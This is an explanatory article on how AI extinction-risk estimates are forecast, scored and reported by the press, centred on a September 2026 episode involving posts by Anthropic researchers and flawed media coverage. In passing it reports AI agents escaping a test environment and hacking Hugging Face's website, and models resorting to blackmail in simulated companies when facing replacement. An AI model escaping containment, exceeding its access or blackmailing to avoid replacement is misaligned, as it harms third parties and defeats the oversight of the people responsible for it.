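The first forecaster's score is better by 0.0099, on a scale where answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Survival is very weak evidence for the first forecaster, because it had a 99% chance if the first was right and a 90% chance if the second was, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. We will get only one such outcome, and we would need more than thirty independent ones to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If humanity dies out instead, the forecaster who said 10% will have the better score by a larger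 margin, but nobody will be alive to calculate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the squared-error score to reveal this habit reliably. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every very small risk and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people worried about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

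Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus and formerly at the institute, replied in August 2024 with *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She first argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They could answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

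Hickman also argues that a change in a forecast can be informative even if the probability itself is doubtful. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, commentators contradicted each other for weeks, while the Metaculus community's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the attack. This is good evidence for forecasting wars but weaker evidence for forecasting extinction, because military forecasters can learn from past invasions and find out within months whether they were right.

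Karger offers a more modest defence, saying that policymakers already assume some level of risk when they debate AI, usually without stating it. Published figures at least let people say where they disagree. Karger also admits that nobody knows how to get reliable answers about events this unlikely, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. Harford adds that smaller disasters happen often enough to check forecasts against, and that we might learn from them about larger ones. If so, the panel's forecasts of accidents that kill 50 people may be its most useful work.

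In practice, this argument is mostly about policy. A newspaper can report what superforecasters believe without vouching for it, as long as the sentence makes clear that it is a belief.

### Track records

Superforecasters are good at ordinary questions, though not as good as the name suggests. On ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, always answering 50% earns a score of 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The near-tie is approximate because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, which means the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

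Their record on AI itself is worse. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI achieved one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

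Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI models that make forecasts have also underestimated progress. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September.

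This is a reason to distrust the lowest risk estimates. The panel's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, so a forecaster who underestimates progress will probably also underestimate the danger. Nobody can say by how much, because Todd scored predictions of AI's capabilities and revenue, and an AI that is better at mathematics, for example, isn't necessarily more likely to kill people.

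The results also don't show that the more worried experts are right. In the same tournament, experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well were as worried about extinction as those who did badly. Neither group has a better record, so a journalist who quotes one should also quote the other.

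### Printing the disagreement

Editors may fear that an article full of ranges and caveats will lose readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an official estimate of a figure such as British unemployment. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and some read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

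Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Neither had much effect on trust in the source. The results were similar for migration statistics, regardless of readers' views on immigration. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw different versions of the unemployment rate, and adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" had no detectable effect on trust. Calling the figure "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers in the online test of that word didn't notice any uncertainty, so the word can't replace a range.

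All of those figures described the present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first confirmed the pattern with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either current Covid deaths or a projection for the following week. Giving a range didn't significantly reduce trust in either case, even when the range ran from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. Saying only that the number was uncertain again made people trust it less. However, an earlier study that they cite found that giving a range for future Covid deaths lowered trust in scientists.

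Caveats in words can work if they are specific. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 guide, describes an experiment in which readers of news articles about cancer research trusted both the scientist and the journalist more when the scientist acknowledged the study's limitations. A caveat such as "no comparable event has ever happened" gives readers a reason for the doubt, unlike "this could be higher or lower".

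None of these experiments involved extinction, and their ranges were margins of error around a measurement or a model's projection. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is instead a disagreement between two groups. Printing "between 0.12% and 20%" would suggest that one study had narrowed the risk to that range, and some readers would settle on 10%, which neither group believed. It is better to name each group beside its number.

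Replacing the numbers with words would make matters worse. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader taking "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people on average understood "rare" as a 10% risk, but interpretations varied widely. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "unlikely" usually conveys anything up to about 30%, so it would cover both the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%.

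Official scales for putting probabilities into words can still mislead readers. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) quotes the American intelligence agencies' guideline, under which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An editor who followed it could correctly describe Hinton's 10% to 20% as "very unlikely", which would reassure most readers even though Hinton meant his estimate as a warning.

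Numbers have the same problem to a lesser degree, because people disagree about which ones are high. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for the label. A comparison from the same source can help readers judge the size of a risk. For instance, the four AI models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6% and the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause, including AI, at 8.5%.

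## The "over 10%" post of September 2026 and how it was covered

The p(doom) figure behind the panic of September 2026 came from a reply on X, not from a survey or a forecasting panel. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that people who sound measured in the press express the same fear privately. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

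Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI behave as its makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios reprinted all three posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

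| Author | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | none |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | above 10% |
| Marks | human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "could happen in the next few years" | none |

Hubinger's sentence is a better forecast than Amodei's answer on stage a year earlier, because it includes an event, a deadline and the word "personally". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks estimating the odds of annihilation is useless, still credited Hubinger in his newsletter Interconnects with being clear about the event. Marks was less clear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. Marks may have meant a permanent loss of human control, but a reporter would have had to ask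 him.

Hubinger gave no basis for his number and no upper limit, so ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He did explain what kind of AI he had in mind. According to a BBC report, reprinted in part in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity. The BBC also noted that he had not spelled out how AI would kill everyone.

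Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. Forlini suggests that this one spread because Hubinger backed Coxon so quickly, and because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of the company Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong.

### What changed in the retelling

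The deadline was the detail that reporters most often changed. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post correctly, but a few paragraphs later she describes a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". She seems to have merged the two posts. An Irish Times column has the same error in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" above it, which many readers would take to mean by 2030. Axios's story, which includes the three posts, opens by saying that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade".

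This is a large error. Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in every year. The risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030, about 4.3 years, is then

1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044, or about 4%.

So moving the deadline to 2030 while keeping the 10% more than doubles the risk that Hubinger described. The exaggeration is probably even larger, because he was worried about AI that doesn't exist yet and presumably puts more of the risk in the later years.

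Some coverage also attributed the estimate to more people than had made it. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that "Anthropic researchers" had warned about rogue AI, "placing the odds in the double-digits". Only one researcher, Hubinger, had given those odds, and the story's next paragraph quotes him writing "I personally". Another Axios story that week correctly attributed the odds to Hubinger alone. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, went furthest by titling his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, which presents one employee's fear as a threat from the company.

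Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from the headline. Her article's summary usefully includes Hubinger's view that current risks are low, but it also adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not set in his reply. If he meant his figure as an overall estimate, it already allows for the chance that somebody develops good safeguards in time, so the risk without them would be higher than 10%.

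*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published by Semafor, cites Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. But the summary under that headline quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is not the same as extinction. His warning is serious, but it is conditional and stops short of extinction. In a passage that Axios quotes, he wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result.

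Some headlines were good. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* goes on to include the ten-year limit and attribute the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher. The line beneath it reads "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", which helps American football fans picture a 10% chance but is an odd comparison to put under a warning of extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also includes the attribution but not the deadline.

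Both headlines have a small fault, probably because their writers were trying to quote accurately. Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and gave a probability in the next sentence. The headlines combined the two into a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which might mean a 10% chance that AI will be powerful enough to do so. He evidently meant a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Paraphrasing him with "will kill" would have been more faithful than quoting "could kill."

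Axios also explained the limits of the warnings well, telling readers in two sentences next to the posts that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

### The aircraft comparison

To show how the number sounds outside AI companies, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there was a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe" and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

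The comparison fits Hubinger's position in that he is worried about the next generation, not the one people are using. The number fits less well. Shendruk points out that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from over a hundred years of safety data, so passengers would reasonably assume that Boeing's safety chief had calculated the figure. Hubinger had no comparable data. It's also unclear what "ends in catastrophe" means for a generation of aircraft. It could mean a one-in-ten chance that any plane of that generation ever crashes, which would be a very good record, or a one-in-ten chance per flight, which would stop people from flying. Passengers can also protect themselves by refusing to board, but refusing to use AI doesn't protect anyone from superintelligence that somebody else builds.

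The second half of the comparison doesn't depend on a percentage. We wouldn't let an aircraft maker carry passengers if its own safety staff said they didn't know how to make the plane safe. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was arguably the more newsworthy part of his post, and reporters can check it by asking the company for its plan. Some coverage still overstated what he wrote. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes "not clearly on track" but then reports that Anthropic "is not on a path" to a solution, which leaves out his uncertainty.

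### Irving's 50%

Within a month, Geoffrey Irving published a higher estimate. Irving was then chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute and had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In the next paragraph he writes, "I'm not claiming precision." He says the figure reflects how many of the most basic questions about AI's future remain unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course.

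TIME's description of the page, which search engines and social networks typically display under a link, includes the sentence with the 50% figure but nothing about precision. About an hour after the essay appeared, newsroomamerica.com published a summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), with the headline "TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity". Irving's disclaimer that he is not claiming precision appears in the second sentence of the summary, so people who read only the headline would have missed it. The summary also begins "TIME is reporting that", although TIME had published an opinion essay, not a news report.

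The disclaimer changes what the number means. A person might say 50% after weighing strong evidence on both sides, or because they have no idea. Irving seems to be between the two, since he gives reasons for alarm but thinks the main disputes could go either way. A headline could convey most of this with "roughly even odds" and his name. Anyone repeating his "two to 10 years" should also take care, because it is the period in which he thinks our actions will decide the outcome, and he doesn't say when people would die.

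### Should the press have printed the number?

Shendruk thinks journalists should stop treating such figures as statistics. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it rests on the speaker's reputation instead of data. Jake Gold, a software engineer, makes a similar case to people at AI companies in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He doesn't object to public warnings, but he objects to the percentage because he thinks the public will hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume that an established field supports it. He notes that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and argues that alignment researchers rarely know much about biology, government or how complex systems fail.

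Gold is right about what readers assume, and a reporter can correct that assumption by explaining that Hubinger studies how AI models behave and that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The point about Hubinger's age is weaker, because Hinton has worked on AI for decades and his own unadjusted figure is far higher.

Leaving the number out also has drawbacks. The fact that a safety lead at a major AI company holds this belief is important, whether or not the belief is sound. Without the figure, a reporter would have to use a phrase like Christiano's "meaningful risk", which could mean 1% or 50%. Shendruk and Gold both had to print the number to explain what was wrong with it. Their argument works much better as advice to the speaker, who can choose to describe the danger some other way, than as advice to a journalist once the number is public.

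Harford asks what the forecast is for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help someone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe maker who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't considered whether laptops and games consoles would supply it. Even if their forecast was perfect, the company would have been unprepared. An interviewer could apply this by spending less time on the percentage and more on what the researcher thinks will happen first and what would prevent it.

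Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wanted more detail from Coxon. A friend who covers arts and culture in local news had asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse. Coxon's post didn't answer that question, and it included no documents, named projects or proposed law. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told readers that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on anything, because he hadn't revealed any non-public information. This criticism applies to Coxon's claims about irresponsible conduct by companies, since emails and test results can document such conduct, and reporters should have pressed him for examples. But no leaked email could establish the probability of extinction, so the criticism doesn't apply to his claim about that.

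Axios argued for prominent coverage. Its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the AI companies and found them increasingly spooked. Since these people see models that the public hasn't, Axios argued, it would be "reckless not to take them seriously". Their access is a good reason to report their alarm but a weaker reason to trust their number, because they can learn from an unreleased model how fast AI is improving, but not how likely it is to kill everyone. Reporters should ask them what they have seen and, if the answer is confidential, tell readers so.

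### Who stood to gain

Hubinger posted weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic shares that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. The marketing theory has some logic, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and strict regulation could protect the companies that already lead.

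The technology journalist Karl Bode, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), accuses the press of falling for talk of doom, which he argues exaggerates what the software can do, helps the industry get the laws it wants and distances executives from their own bad choices. But he describes the story as a false claim that software had gained human-level awareness, and none of the three posts mentions awareness. He also writes that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep). He may have earned a lot from salaries or at OpenAI, but by his account he gave up a stake in one of the most valuable companies in the world shortly before it was due to go public, which is strong evidence that he wasn't trying to raise its share price.

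We learn nothing from it about Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. A reporter should ask them whether they own shares and print their answers. Even if they do own shares, it's hard to see "we do not yet have a plan" as a sales pitch to investors. Similar warnings come from people with less to gain financially, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Reporters should also disclose the financial interests of people who offer reassurance, such as Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate and sells chips to AI companies.

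Philip Ball's criticism in Prospect magazine doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, so journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. He was dismayed by how little they asked about where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been better to ask how Hinton knew.

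Shendruk and Bode add that extinction stories distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Shendruk cites the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam in which deepfakes of Canada's prime minister helped cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. These harms deserve coverage, but a count of incidents can't show whether people worry less about scams after reading about extinction. Forlini suspects that existing worries about jobs and data centers instead made the public more willing to listen to Coxon. Distraction may be more of a problem in newsrooms, because a reporter who spends the week on p(doom) has less time to cover fraud.

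### Advice for editors

*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) offers the most practical guidance to come out of the episode. Edwar Davila Montenegro, a physicist and science communicator, wants editors to state in the opening paragraphs what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim, since a laboratory result, an expert's forecast and an imagined scenario deserve different descriptions. He also wants them to keep words like "could" in headlines, link to the original, explain whether a probability is somebody's judgment or the output of a specified model, and disclose the speaker's interests "without treating them as proof that a warning is insincere".

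He is especially wary of dates. For AI to kill everyone by 2030, somebody has to build a dangerous system by then and deploy it, and the system has to defeat the safeguards and then actually eliminate humanity. Each step needs its own argument. It's tempting to guess a probability for each and multiply, but Davila Montenegro warns that this can mislead when the steps are linked. With four steps at 50% each, multiplying gives

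0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

Multiplying four 50% chances to get about 6% is correct only if each 50% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a system capable of the first step would almost certainly manage the other three, the overall risk is close to 50%. A reporter who breaks a forecast into steps to make it look more rigorous can therefore understate the risk by a factor of about eight.

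Stories about p(doom) often cite experiments as support, and he gives two examples of how this goes wrong. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. The researchers had restricted the harmless options, so the test showed that such behavior is possible, not how often it would happen in ordinary use. METR's "time horizon" is how long human experts need for tasks that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. Journalists can easily mistake it for how long an AI can work reliably on its own. Both results are relevant to the danger, but neither includes a probability or date for extinction.

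Linking to the original, which he also recommends, is necessary but doesn't prevent every error. Shendruk linked to Hubinger's post and quoted the relevant part in full, but a few lines later misstated Hubinger's deadline as 2030. An editor would have caught the mistake by checking every later mention of the number against the post, as well as the quotation.
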